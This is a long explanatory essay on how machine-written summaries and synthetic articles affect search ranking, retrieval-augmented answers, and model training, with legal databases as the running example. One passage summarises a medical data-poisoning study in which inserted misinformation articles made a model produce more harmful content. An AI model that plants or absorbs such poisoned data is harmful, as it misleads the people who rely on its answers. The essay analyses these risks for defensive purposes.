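Some researchers consider whether database entries have been reviewed. *Developing SCL2205* describes a 2026 dataset on where proteins sit in the cell, which uses only Swiss-Prot "because of the quality assurance of its records". *A computational workflow for proteome-wide analysis of sulfur-containing amino acid distribution* noted whether each entry was reviewed and treated automated annotations with caution.

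Other papers notice the label but may infer too much from the data. *Deep Prior Framework* trained a model on Swiss-Prot and then tested it on 9.7 million TrEMBL sequences that were supposed to have the target function, of which 91% scored above 0.5. The paper describes TrEMBL as lower in quality but also calls it an independent dataset. Many TrEMBL annotations come from rules that curators based on Swiss-Prot, so a model trained on Swiss-Prot could agree with them even where both were wrong.

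Sometimes researchers don't seem to have looked at the entries at all. In *Limitations of current machine learning models in predicting enzymatic functions*, De Crécy-Lagard, Dias and colleagues (2025) re-examined a *Nature Communications* paper in which a language-model-style program predicted what enzymes do. The paper presented 450 results as new. According to *Deep learning gets the glory, deep fact checking gets ignored* (2025), 135 of them were already in UniProt, and another 148 repeated the same very specific functions implausibly often. One enzyme was predicted to make mycothiol in *E. coli*, which doesn't produce it. An evidence code would not have exposed the mycothiol mistake, but looking up each gene in UniProt would have shown that the 135 results weren't new.

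## Retrieval experiments: what happens when machine-written documents join the collection

Biologists who search UniProt can use its evidence codes to exclude predictions made by software. Most search engines have no such codes, so they rank machine-written and human-written documents together. When a language model answers a question from those results, it uses the few documents at the top as evidence.

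In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026) tested how the retrieved evidence changes as synthetic articles fill a collection. The articles soon took most of the top search results, but the answers stayed about as accurate as before.

### Twenty new articles for every question

The researchers, who work at the search company Naver, took 1,000 questions with known answers from MS MARCO, a large collection of web search questions, and used Google to find ten web pages for each. They then had a small language model, GPT-5-nano, write twenty articles per question, giving it a random combination of the ten pages for each article. They prompted it to act as a specialist in search engine optimization (SEO), the practice of making pages rank highly, and to include distinctive keywords from the original pages.

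The researchers added the articles one at a time until these articles made up two-thirds of each question's pool. As the pool grew, two rankers, BM25 and GPT-5-nano, each picked the top ten documents. BM25 is a standard formula that scores a document by how often it contains the query's words, giving rare words more weight. GPT-5-nano ranked documents by meaning. It also wrote the answers and cited the documents it had used.

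Yu and colleagues tracked the share of synthetic documents in the pool (pool contamination), in the top ten results (exposure contamination) and among the documents cited in the answers (citation contamination).

| Synthetic share of pool | Ranker | Synthetic share of top ten | Synthetic share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | BM25 | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 0% | Language model | 0% | 0% | 68.4% |
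| 33% | BM25 | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| 33% | Language model | 45.1% | 52.7% | 70.2% |
| 50% | BM25 | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| 50% | Language model | 76.0% | 78.5% | 70.9% |
| 67% | BM25 | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |
| 67% | Language model | 80.0% | 81.7% | 70.2% |

When synthetic articles made up 50% of the pool, each question had ten of them and ten web pages. BM25 put an average of 6.8 synthetic articles and 3.2 web pages in the top ten, and the language model put 7.6 articles and 2.4 pages there. Even when the pool had only five synthetic articles, more than four of them usually made the top ten.

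The 80% figure is less dramatic than it looks because the pool by then held twenty articles and ten pages, so a ranker choosing at random would have filled 67% of the top ten with articles on average. The paper describes the language model's preference for synthetic articles as consistently stronger than BM25's, but BM25's was slightly stronger at this point.

### Why the answers stayed accurate

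With BM25, accuracy ended half a percentage point lower than it started. With the language model as ranker, it rose by almost two points.

The main reason is that the synthetic articles were good. GPT-5-mini, a larger model that acted as judge, rated 67% of them correct, compared with 52% of the original web pages. A page presumably failed if it didn't contain the answer, even if everything in it was true. The articles could score higher because each was based on several pages, any of which might contain the answer. If two pages each had a 52% chance of containing it, and the chances were independent, at least one would contain it 77% of the time.

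The experiment also didn't test recursive contamination, in which errors build up through repeated copying, as they can in a protein database. GPT-5-nano wrote every synthetic article directly from the web pages, never from another synthetic article.

Accuracy may also be a poor measure of how much the documents mattered. GPT-5-nano could probably have answered many of the questions from its training alone, and the paper reports no score for it without documents. Using a language model as judge is another weakness. In *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a test of retrieval systems on Canadian case law, researchers examined 25 statements that a model judge had marked as unsupported. About 40% were harmless, such as an opening sentence that described the user's question. A judge that makes the same mistakes throughout would still detect a large fall in accuracy, so the flat trend is more trustworthy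 than the individual scores. The gap between 67% and 52% is less certain, because a judge from the same model family might be more lenient towards machine-written text.

The variety of evidence shrank because most of the top ten documents were now rewrites of the same few web pages. A mistake copied from one of those pages would show up in answer accuracy only if a question happened to concern it.

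### Articles written to mislead

In a second experiment, Yu and colleagues used articles that GPT-5-nano had written without the web pages. A further step replaced names and facts with plausible but wrong ones while keeping the text fluent. The judge rated 38% of these articles correct.

BM25 placed far fewer of the misleading articles in its top ten. They filled 14% of those places when they made up a third of the pool, 24% when they made up half, and 19% when they made up two-thirds. Random selection would have given 33%, 50% and 67%. When the language model ranked the articles, misleading ones never filled more than 0.1% of the top ten. GPT-5-nano hardly ever cited them in its answers, even when BM25 had retrieved them.

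With BM25, accuracy fell from 68.2% to 65.6%, which the researchers treat as evidence of harm. Some of that drop could be noise, because accuracy also fell with the language model as ranker, from 68.4% to 66.6%, after the first five misleading articles joined the pool. Almost none of those articles reached the top ten, so the answering model received practically the same ten web pages both times.

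The researchers conclude that the language model detected and suppressed the bad articles. But it also excluded the 38% that were correct, so it can't have been sorting true from false. It may have excluded the articles because they were vague or off the subject, since they weren't based on pages about the question. BM25 may have ranked them low for a similar reason, because replacing a name can remove a word that the query contains.

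A faulty case summary would be harder to screen out. A summary of *United States v. Washington* that gave the wrong outcome would still have the right parties, the right legal terms and probably the right facts. This experiment gives no reason to expect a retrieval system to rank it lower.

### Keywords or prose

The first experiment doesn't show that either ranker favours machine prose. GPT-5-nano was given keywords and told to write articles that would rank well, but no human writer was given the same pages and instructions for comparison. The articles were also more often correct, and a good ranker should rank a document higher if it answers the question.

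Huang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that keywords mattered more than style in BM25's rankings. In *How Do LLM-Generated Texts Impact Term-Based Retrieval Models?*, they had a language model rewrite the documents in eight collections while keeping their meaning. For queries written by people, BM25 ranked the human versions higher in all eight. When GPT-4 reworded the queries, this preference shrank in every collection and slightly reversed in three.

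BM25 only counts words, so it ranks documents higher when they share more words with the query. Two people, or two models, tend to choose more similar words than a person and a model do. Huang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between BM25's rankings and how closely the vocabulary of the documents matched that of the queries.

This may matter for CanLII's Search+, where a language model writes the queries. If the search index also contains summaries written by a language model, the queries may match the wording of those summaries better than the judges' wording. The alternative terms in each query could weaken this effect, which nobody seems to have measured.

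### Source bias and how researchers measure it

In 2024, Dai and colleagues reported that several neural retrievers, which compare texts as vectors, favoured machine-written passages. They named this source bias. In *Perplexity Trap* (2025), Wang, Dai and others argued that these retrievers mistake low perplexity for relevance. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and machine-written text tends to score low.

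Two papers from 2026 instead trace much of the bias to how developers train retrievers. In relevance training, a retriever sees a question, a passage people have marked as relevant and some other passages. It learns to place the question's vector close to that of the marked passage. According to *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval* (Xion and Nejdl, 2026), developers very often use the MS MARCO dataset for this training, and they used it for the retrievers behind the 2024 finding.

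Xion and Nejdl tested retrievers before and after relevance training. They used two collections in which every human passage had a counterpart rewritten by the model Llama 2. SciFact has 5,183 scientific passages and 300 test queries, and NQ320K has 109,739 passages and 7,830 queries. Each retriever searched the human and machine versions together, and the researchers scored the same ranking twice, once counting only the human passages as correct and once only the machine versions.

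They then calculated the relative difference between the two scores:

relative difference = (*H* − *M*) / ((*H* + *M*) / 2) × 100%

*H* is the score for human passages and *M* the score for machine passages. A positive result means the retriever favoured human text. The paper prints the formula with *H* + *M* as the denominator, but its figures match only if the denominator is the average of *H* and *M*, as here. The scale therefore runs from −200 to +200.

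Both scores use NDCG, a standard measure that gives more credit for relevant passages near the top. For the first result alone, it is simply the percentage of queries for which a correct passage came first. These are the relative differences on that measure for one retriever, Contriever:

| Relevance training | SciFact | NQ320K |
|---|---|---|
| None | +19.9 | +17.7 |
| MS MARCO | −25.5 | −22.6 |
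| The test collection's own human passages | −16.5 | +96.4 |
| Machine versions of those passages | −57.1 | −49.7 |

The SciFact differences are less striking when expressed as query counts. Without relevance training, Contriever ranked the correct human-written passage first for 83 of the 300 queries and the machine-written version first for 68. After training on MS MARCO, the counts were 72 and 93, respectively.

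The formula exaggerates differences for retrievers that rarely find the right passage. AugTriever scored −75.9 on SciFact after training on MS MARCO because it ranked a correct machine passage first for about 20 queries and a correct human passage first for 9. The score can also get the direction of the bias wrong. In an example from Huang and colleagues' 2025 paper, the top ten results contained six human and four machine passages. The top two, both human, had no relevance judgments, so they earned no credit and the score favoured the machine text.

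Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, avoided this problem by subtracting the machine-written share of the top five results from the human-written share, with both weighted by rank. Scores range from −1 to +1. They tested 13 retrievers on 14 datasets. The five with relevance training favoured machine text on every dataset, although nine of the 70 differences weren't statistically significant. The other eight had mixed preferences.

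Training on MS MARCO seems to replace each retriever's erratic preferences with a fairly uniform, mild one, usually for machine text. Both papers describe the training as a consistent push towards machine text, but their tables also show shifts the other way. In Huang and colleagues' tests, where higher scores favour human text, Contriever moved towards machine text on MS MARCO passages, from +0.280 to +0.012, but about as far towards human text on another dataset, HotpotQA, from −0.273 to −0.004. In Xion and Nejdl's results, training weakened or reversed an existing preference for machine text in three of eight comparisons.

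In a summary of five datasets, Huang and colleagues' relevance-trained retrievers favored machine-written text only mildly. Their average scores were between −0.093 and −0.150, so machine text took about 55% to 58% of the weighted top five when it made up half of each collection. In the Naver experiment, where the pool was also half machine-written, machine text made up 76% of GPT-5-nano's top ten. The rankers and measures differ, but the gap suggests that keywords and content explain more of the Naver result than prose style does.

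### Why relevance training has this effect

Huang and colleagues found that the passages people had marked as relevant in MS MARCO were more predictable and used slightly more specific words than the rest of the collection. Machine-written passages differ from human ones in the same two ways, so a retriever that learns to treat those qualities as signs of relevance will also score machine-written passages higher.

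This differs slightly from the 2025 perplexity explanation, and the evidence for perplexity alone is weak. Xion and Nejdl tested whether retrievers gave higher scores to the version of a passage that was more predictable to them. This happened close to 50% of the time, as expected by chance. Huang and colleagues did find a link across 57.6 million query-document pairs, but the correlations were no stronger than −0.033.

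Experiments that change the training give better evidence. A retriever learns from irrelevant passages as well as relevant ones. When Huang and colleagues drew the irrelevant passages from those that people had marked as relevant to other questions, relevant and irrelevant passages had a similar style, and the average score was only −0.023, compared with −0.097 for the standard mix. The less biased retriever was also worse at finding relevant passages.

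They also found a correction that needs no retraining. They averaged the difference between the vectors of machine passages and their human counterparts, and scaled it to a length of one to get a direction *n*. They then removed that direction from each passage's vector *v*:

*v′* = *v* − (*v* · *n*)*n*

This removed about 90% of the average bias from one retriever and between a third and a half from the other four. The researchers present relevance training as a plausible contributor to source bias but don't claim it is the only cause.

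### When a model retrieves its own answers

In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) fed synthetic articles back into the writing of new ones, which Yu and colleagues did not do. Druck and Smith had a language model answer a question ten times from web pages, expanded one of the answers into an article, added it to the pool and asked the question again. In another version, they replaced all the sources at once.

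Of 1,528 simulations with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, 79.6% ended in collapse. For questions about the best products, places or people, collapse meant that all ten answers named the same ones. For advice questions, it meant that the answers in every compared pair were paraphrases of each other. Items that were common at the start didn't always survive. In answers about the best video games of all time, *Half-Life* appeared in all ten at the start and in none by the tenth round.

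The model cited an article based on its own answer 38.9% of the time, other AI-generated pages 9.4% of the time and human-written pages 7.4% of the time. An article that answers the exact question is a convenient source, so Druck and Smith compared only sources that had top marks for relevance, organisation and directness. The gap remained, at 38.2% versus 13.3%. Once they controlled for quality, AI authorship by itself made no difference. They can't tell whether the model favoured its own style or agreed with its own conclusions.

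No new human writing entered the pool, and the questions were open-ended, unlike "What is the filing deadline?", which should get the same answer every time. A case summary also differs from Druck and Smith's articles because the model writes it from one opinion before anyone has asked a question. A closer legal parallel would be a firm that saves its AI tool's research memos in the collection the tool searches. If someone later asks the tool a similar question, the old memo may take the place of cases in the search results.

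### How far this applies to a legal database

On the open web, anyone can publish twenty articles on one subject, but CanLII has at most a few machine-written summaries of a given decision, and each belongs to a decision with its own page. CanLII's staff also know which text a model wrote, so they don't need software to detect it.

Summaries can make up a large share of search results even when they are a small share of the collection. Suppose each opinion is split into 40 passages and its summary into four. The summaries would be about 9% of the collection. But a summary puts the facts, the issue and the outcome close together, while a judge may spread them over thirty pages. A system that fetched the ten passages most similar to a query could easily return ten summaries of ten different cases.

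The publisher can prevent this because summaries and opinions are in separate fields. It can leave summaries out of the search, or use them to find a case and then give the language model only passages from the opinion. The second method keeps most of the benefit for CanLII's French-speaking users, who need the summary to find an English decision.

Summaries can still mislead a search, as an example from Reuter and colleagues shows. They asked whether Evelozcity's non-disclosure agreement let the other party independently develop similar information. Without summaries, the search returned another company's agreement. With a short general summary attached to each passage, it found the right clause. With a summary designed by legal experts, it found the right agreement but returned useless introductory boilerplate, even though lawyers considered the expert summary more informative.

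Overall, attaching summaries roughly halved the rate at which the search picked the wrong document. The tests covered contracts and privacy policies, not court decisions, and none used an incorrect summary.

CanLII's uneven coverage could also affect how cases rank. A decision with a summary in the index has extra words that a query can match, so it may rank above an equally relevant decision without one. CanLII could check this by running the same searches with and without the summary field.

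The results for neural retrievers are harder to apply to commercial systems. MS MARCO consists of web questions, whereas a legal publisher may train its retriever on legal ones. Contriever's scores of −16.5 and +96.4 show how much the choice of training data can matter. Commercial publishers could run the paired-passage test on their own systems, but none seems to have published a result.

### What an answer loses when it cites a summary

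An answer is grounded when the source it cites supports its claims. Suppose a summary wrongly presents the trial court's view in *Doo v. Packwood* as the holding, as Westlaw's assistant did. A research tool that retrieves this summary could repeat it accurately and cite it. Software that compares the answer with the retrieved text would find a perfect match, even though the appeals court decided the opposite.

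The check covers only one of two steps. If 95% of the statements in summaries are faithful to the opinion, and 95% of the statements in answers are faithful to the summary, only about 90% of the answers' statements will be faithful to the opinion. The software would still report 95%. (Both rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that two mistakes never cancel out.)

A summary can also lose the difference between what a court decided and what one of its judges thought. *CanLegalRAGBench* includes an answer that presented a minority opinion in *Canada v. Vavilov*, a leading Supreme Court of Canada decision, as binding law. A model with the full decision can identify whose reasons are whose, but a model working from a summary that merges them can't separate them. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (2026) describes this sort of error as typical of legal tools with retrieval, which tend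 to cite real documents in outdated or incomplete ways instead of inventing them.

Some systems already rely on summaries. *Augmented Question-guided Retrieval (AQgR) of Indian Case Law* (2025) describes one that uses structured summaries to relate the facts of a new case to legal issues. Researchers don't seem to have published an experiment in which they put wrong summaries into a legal index and counted how many errors reached the answers.

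The closest experiment is *Do Senior Agents Do Their Job?* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which gave eight language models the role of judge in 120 US Supreme Court cases. One side's argument contained a false statement about the case's history, such as what the lower court had decided, while the official record in the same folder was correct. The models repeated the false statement as fact in 111 of 3,832 rulings, or 2.9%. The true rate may be lower, because human reviewers confirmed only five of a sample of 15 such errors.

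This result is reassuring where a model can open the record, but in a system that retrieves only summaries, the model would have no record to compare them with. The models may also have drawn on training data about these famous cases, which wouldn't help with an obscure tribunal decision.

The same researchers also tested how well models pass on the limits of a claim. The models wrote reports for British parliamentary inquiries from written evidence in which two witnesses had each qualified a main claim with two limits, such as a small sample or a restricted period. Of the 1,931 claims that the reports cited, 39% appeared without either limit. The rate was 33% when the instructions spelled out the report writer's duties and 47% when they did not. Claude Opus 5 did best, at 20% with either set of instructions. These rates are rough, because three human reviewers of a sample put the overall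 rate at anywhere from 14% to 85%.

A research tool could recover a limit that a summary leaves out, like the one missing from Davis's *Hawley* syllabus, by following the paragraph links in CanLII's summaries before it answers. If it reads only the summary, neither the tool nor the lawyer who reads its answer has any sign that the limit existed.

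## From databases into training data: the Ross case and the model-collapse experiments

Developers can also train models on derived text, which is much harder to remove from a trained model than from a search index. The best-documented legal example involves human-written headnotes. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained a legal search engine on material adapted from Westlaw's headnotes. Thomson Reuters sued it for copyright infringement in 2020, and the court records show in unusual detail how the headnotes became training data.

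### From headnote to memo to model

Ross wanted its search engine to answer plain-language questions with passages from court opinions. It had about ten million opinions to search, but the software first had to learn what a good answer looked like. Judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, describes how Ross and its contractors trained it:

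1. A Westlaw editor had written a headnote, normally of no more than 800 characters, and linked it to a passage in the opinion.
2. A contractor called LegalEase turned the headnote into a question.
3. LegalEase put four to six passages from opinions under the question in a memo and labelled each one great, good, topical or irrelevant.
4. Ross converted about 25,000 of these memos into a machine-readable format and trained its model to recognise which passages answer which questions.

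The memos relied on Westlaw's editors for the wording of the questions, and the passage labelled "great" was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote. If an editor had misread an opinion, the question and its supposed best answer could both have been wrong in the same way.

Suppose a memo had used Davis's syllabus for *Hawley v. Diller*. Its question would have asked whether anyone who buys timber land before the government issues a patent can be a good-faith purchaser, and its "great" answer would have been a passage about a cancelled claim. The model would have learned a slightly wrong match between question and passage, but one bad memo in 25,000 would probably have made little difference. A habit shared by many editors, such as leaving out the limits on holdings, could have mattered more because it would have affected thousands of memos.

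Ross's search engine didn't write text of its own. At the Third Circuit's oral argument in *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2026), Ross's lawyer, Mark Davies, said there was "no risk of hallucinations" because the answers were all quotations. Using only quotations rules out invented cases, but a real quotation can still mislead if it states a view the court rejected, as in *Doo v. Packwood*.

Davies also said that Ross had used only 0.08% of Westlaw's 28 million headnotes, or about 22,400, and that its engine could still answer any sort of legal question. If so, a small amount of derived text can affect how a tool searches millions of opinions. But Davies had an obvious reason to emphasise how little Ross took, and he was describing the product rather than reporting a test of it. When a judge asked whether Ross could have written its questions from the opinions themselves, he agreed that it could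 have, though the headnotes were more convenient.

Proving where the questions had come from required a close comparison of texts. Ross's own expert identified 2,830 headnotes that closely resembled the memo questions but differed from the opinions. The trial judge checked them and found that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying of 2,243. This method works only when the headnote differs from the opinion. If an editor had used the court's exact words, a question adapted from the headnote would look the same as one written from the opinion.

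### What the courts decided

On February 11, 2025, Judge Stephanos Bibas ruled for Thomson Reuters on those 2,243 headnotes. According to HHR Art Law (2025), he compared an editor to a sculptor, who makes something original by "chiseling away the surrounding mass". He also rejected Ross's defence of fair use, which allows some copying without permission, because Ross had used the headnotes to build a competitor to Westlaw, even though they weren't very creative and Ross hadn't shown them to the public.

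The Third Circuit upheld the ruling on September 29, 2026. Ross asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that "at every turn, the panel asked the wrong question" (Law360, *Westlaw AI Fight Warrants Full Court Review, 3rd Circ. Told*). The court refused on December 2, and Ross, which closed in 2021, now plans to ask the Supreme Court to take the case (Faisal, 2026, *AI Copyright Case Heads to the Supreme Court*).

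Bibas's comparison also explains why headnotes matter as training data. An editor's choice of what to keep isn't in the opinion, so a model trained on headnotes learns from the editor's judgment as well as the court's. But the case offers no evidence that a chatbot trained on headnotes would repeat their mistakes. The ruling gives Westlaw's competitors a reason to avoid its headnotes, accurate or not, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to avoid free summaries that are wrong.

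### Open legal collections

Developers can get court opinions without Westlaw. CourtListener has more than nine million decisions from over 2,000 courts, according to Free Law Project's *Legal Data Resources*. *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* (2025) lists it among the sources for open training data. *Comparing the Performance of NLP Toolkits and Evaluation measures in Legal Tech* (2021) describes language models trained on 6,725,065 cases from another large source, Harvard's Caselaw Access Project. In Canada, Wallace and Rehaag intended their open collection partly for pre-training, the first and largest stage of training a language model.

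CourtListener keeps opinions and summaries apart, so a developer can download the opinions alone. Free Law Project stores the text of each opinion separately from the case record, and LawForge's technical documentation lists the syllabus as a field of that record. The short descriptions that later judges wrote when citing a case are separate too. The Harvard data also has a separate field for opinions. In *What data do we have?*, the Caselaw Access Project warns that software produced the text of the cases and of the material printed before them from scanned pages, without human review.

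These divisions are useful only if the developer preserves them. Language models train on plain text, and a script that joined all the fields of a record would put the syllabus directly before the opinion, possibly with nothing marking the boundary. Even without the syllabus, a copy of *Mata v. Avianca* would still contain the fake *Varghese* opinion, because the court attached that opinion to its decision.

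Cleaning training data can remove a warning but leave the summary it refers to. Justia's page for *Singhal & Co., Inc. v. VersaTech, Inc*, a 2020 decision by Judge James Bredar, has a notice that AI helped write "some case metadata and case summaries", without identifying which ones, and that these may be inaccurate. If the same notice appears on thousands of pages, software that strips out repeated text before training could easily delete it.

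Summaries would be a small part of most legal training sets. Wallace and Rehaag's collection, for example, has 34,256 Federal Court decisions with about 410 million tokens (the words and word fragments that language models process), or roughly 12,000 per decision. Adding a 500-token summary to each decision would make summaries about 4% of the text.

### How models collapse

Even a small share of machine-written text could become a problem if each new model learned from the output of the one before. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov and colleagues, 2024) made this concern famous. The researchers further trained OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta, on Wikipedia articles. They then had it write continuations of passages from those articles and used these to train the next model.

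When the researchers used none of the original text after the first round, perplexity on real Wikipedia text rose from about 20 to 28, which means the models became worse at predicting it. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval building produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance fell only slightly.

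Suppose the real data follow a bell curve with variance *σ*², a measure of how widely they spread around their average. A simple model learns the average and variance from *n* samples. It then generates *n* new samples, and the next model learns from those alone.

The usual maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance is slightly too low, because it measures distances from the average of the samples, which is closer to them than the true average is. Each round therefore multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/*n*. After *t* rounds,

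expected variance = (1 − 1/*n*)<sup>*t*</sup> × *σ*².

With *n* = 100, about 37% of the variance remains on average after 100 rounds. A few runs with unusually high variance pull up that average, and a typical run keeps only about 13%. The centre of the curve also drifts, typically by about 0.8 of the original standard deviation.

Dividing by *n* − 1 instead of *n* when estimating the variance would keep the expected variance constant, but a typical run would still lose nearly two-thirds of its variance. Larger samples help much more. With *n* = 10,000, the expected variance after 100 rounds is still about 99% of the original.

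When models are trained on the output of other models, rare information disappears first. If one document in 200 mentions an unusual legal doctrine, a random sample of 100 documents has about a 61% chance of missing it. A model trained only on that sample has no example of the doctrine to learn from, and neither does any model trained on its output.

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) lists three sources of error: limited samples, a model too simple to represent the real data, and a training process that fails to find the best fit. Collapse can widen a model's output as well as narrow it. In *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026), a distribution became more spread out over the generations when only 10% of each round's data was fresh and real.

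### Replacing old data or adding to it

In practice, developers don't have to discard their old data whenever a new model appears. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) raised this objection in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* and compared replacing the old data with adding to it. Their mathematical result is for linear regression, which fits a straight line, or its equivalent with more variables, to noisy data.

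Let *v* be the expected error of the first model, trained on real data. If each new batch of synthetic data replaces the last one, each later model has the previous model's error plus a new error of about the same size. After *t* models, the expected error is *tv*.

If each batch joins the pool instead, batch number *t* makes up only 1/*t* of the data. Its noise moves the fitted line 1/*t* as far, which adds *v*/*t*² to the expected squared error. The total is

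*v*(1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*t*²),

which never exceeds *vπ*²/6, or about 1.64*v*. After 100 models, the expected error is 100*v* with replacement and about 1.63*v* with accumulation. The team's experiments with small language models also found that accumulation prevented the steady decline.

This is a strong argument against the claim that collapse is inevitable, but synthetic data is still not as good as real data. A hundred batches of real data would have cut the error to about *v*/100, so the model trained on accumulated synthetic data has more than 160 times the error of one trained on the same amount of real data.

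Whether that counts as collapse depends on the definition. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) defines it as error significantly above what the same amount of natural data would give. By that definition this model has collapsed, but it hasn't if collapse means error that keeps growing. The differing definitions probably explain some, though not all, of the disagreement in this field. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) points out that accumulation itself prevents collapse only under certain mathematical conditions.

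### When new real data keep arriving

Gerstgrasser and colleagues' regression model includes only one batch of real data, at the start. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (Wang, Niu and Li, 2026) studies a situation closer to the web, where people and models both keep publishing. Each round adds new real and synthetic samples to all the earlier data, and the next model trains on the whole pool. The fraction of each round's new data that is real is *α*.

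They make two main assumptions. The first is that the model can learn from clean data, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as *n*<sup>−*p*</sup> as the number of samples *n* grows. This must hold for the real distribution and for the mixtures that arise during training. The second is that the measure of error is convex, meaning the error of a mixture can't exceed the weighted average of the errors of its parts.

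Under those assumptions, the error after *t* rounds shrinks at least as fast as

*t*<sup>−min(*p*, *α*)</sup>,

with an extra logarithmic factor when *p* and *α* are equal. The model therefore converges on the real distribution even though nobody removes the synthetic data. Wang and colleagues also report that experiments with simulations, images and text supported the theory.

However, the guaranteed limit on the error can fall extremely slowly. When *α* is smaller than *p*, halving the limit takes 2<sup>1/*α*</sup> times as many rounds, which is 16 times as many if a quarter of the new data is real and 1,024 times as many if a tenth is. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) argues that even 1% real data "changes the qualitative picture", but at 1%, halving the limit would take about 10<sup>30</sup> times as many rounds. Actual errors might fall faster, since the formula gives only an upper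 limit.

These results are fairly reassuring for legal collections. Courts keep issuing decisions, databases keep the old ones, and CanLII's summaries come from the decisions, not from earlier summaries. Legal collections are therefore much closer to accumulation than to Shumailov and colleagues' experiment. The results would be less reassuring if judges drafted many new decisions with language models, because developers would then count machine-written text as real data.

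Wang and colleagues show that when the supposedly real data have a fixed bias, the model still converges, but on the biased distribution. If most descriptions of case law in a training set left out the limits on holdings, more of the same text wouldn't correct the model. They also find that correcting the bias in later data can stop it from persisting, if the correction is accurate enough.

A loss of variety could also be hard to notice. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Briesch and others, in which a language model trained repeatedly on a mixture of new and generated text stayed largely coherent while its output became less diverse. A legal model with the same problem might write sensible answers that rarely mention unusual defences.

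### Learning one false statement

The mathematics of model collapse describes a whole distribution, so it is of very little use in predicting whether a model will learn a particular false statement. One wrong summary among CanLII's 950,000 would hardly change the distribution of the text, but it could cause a model to give the wrong holding for that case. A model can also lose variety without stating anything false. Keeping old data protects against that loss, but it also keeps any wrong summary the data contains.

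A model is more likely to reproduce text that appears often in its training data. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks*, found that, on average, language models generated a sequence that appeared ten times in the data about 1,000 times as often as one that appeared once. They measured exact repetition, but a model could memorise a false sentence and still answer a question about the case correctly, or learn the false claim without memorising any sentence that states it.

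Alber and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of false claims more directly in *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*. In one experiment, they replaced one million of 100 billion training tokens with vaccine misinformation from about 2,000 generated articles. The model trained on this data produced 4.8% more harmful content. This shows that false text can affect a model even when it is a tiny share of the training data, but 2,000 articles pushing claims about one subject are very different from one mistaken case summary.

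There doesn't seem to be a published figure for how many repetitions it takes to teach a model a false holding. The number probably depends on the model's size and on how often the training data state the correct holding. For a famous case such as *Casey*, hundreds of later opinions and articles would counter a bad summary. For an obscure tribunal decision, the only correct source might be the decision itself, which may never state its holding in one clear sentence. A model may therefore learn an error about a little-known case from fewer copies, though far fewer people would ask about that case.

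The context of each copy matters too. *Varghese* must appear in many training documents by now, but most of them describe it as fake, so repetition may well have taught models that the case isn't real. Gracia's test of officially corrected EU laws is another reason for caution, because the model trained on a collection containing the errors didn't favour them.

### Deduplication and filtering

Deduplication, the removal of repeated text before training, is the obvious remedy for a false statement that has spread by copying. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee et al., 2022) reports that one 61-word sentence appeared more than 60,000 times in a widely used web dataset. Models trained on deduplicated data produced memorised text about a tenth as often.

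This would help if fifty websites had copied the same faulty summary, but much less if fifty lawyers had read it and described the case in their own words, because the software would be processing fifty different sentences.

Deduplication could even make an error worse. The original and corrected versions of the EU directive on road transport workers are nearly identical, so a program that treats them as duplicates and keeps whichever it found first may discard the correction. To avoid this, the program would have to identify the current version, which it could do from the date or the word "corrigendum" only if an earlier cleaning step hadn't removed them.

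Developers could also try to filter out machine-written text. *SynthSentry* (2026) notes that existing remedies for collapse assume the developer controls the training loop, knows which model generated the text, or has labels. Developers who collect pages from the open web usually have none of these. CanLII's labels would make filtering easy, but only if they were copied along with the text.

Another approach is to check the synthetic data against a reliable source. *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) describes a system in which one model generates new training questions and a "strong verified labeler" supplies the answers. Each new model trains on all the verified examples collected so far. The equivalent for case summaries would be to have someone compare each summary with the decision it describes, as the judges of Nova Scotia's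 Court of Appeal did in their trial.

A filter that looks only for machine-written text would discard an accurate AI summary from CanLII and keep Davis's misleading syllabus for *Hawley v. Diller*, because it doesn't check accuracy.

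## Labels, exclusion and verification rules: what each would catch

Developers filter training data because they often can't tell where a text came from. Publishers and courts can act earlier by labeling text when they create it, excluding some text, or holding a person responsible for each citation in a filing.

### Signed records and the C2PA standard

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) is an industry group that Adobe, Microsoft, the BBC and others founded in 2021. Its standard attaches a signed record, called a manifest, to a file. The software that creates the file records facts about it, such as which program produced it and when, and computes a hash, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the content. It then signs both with a private cryptographic key. Anyone can use the matching public key to check who signed the record and whether the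 content has changed since.

A valid signature doesn't show that a document is accurate or still in force. If a publisher signed a summary that misstated a holding, the signature would pass every check. If Judge Neals's court had signed his CorMedix opinion, copies would still have passed after he withdrew it.

C2PA works best for images, video and files such as PDFs, which have room for a manifest. Pasting a paragraph into an email usually loses the manifest. Newer versions of the standard can embed one in plain text as invisible characters, but retyping removes them and some programs strip them out. If even one word is changed, the text also no longer matches the hash.

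### Watermarks in the choice of words

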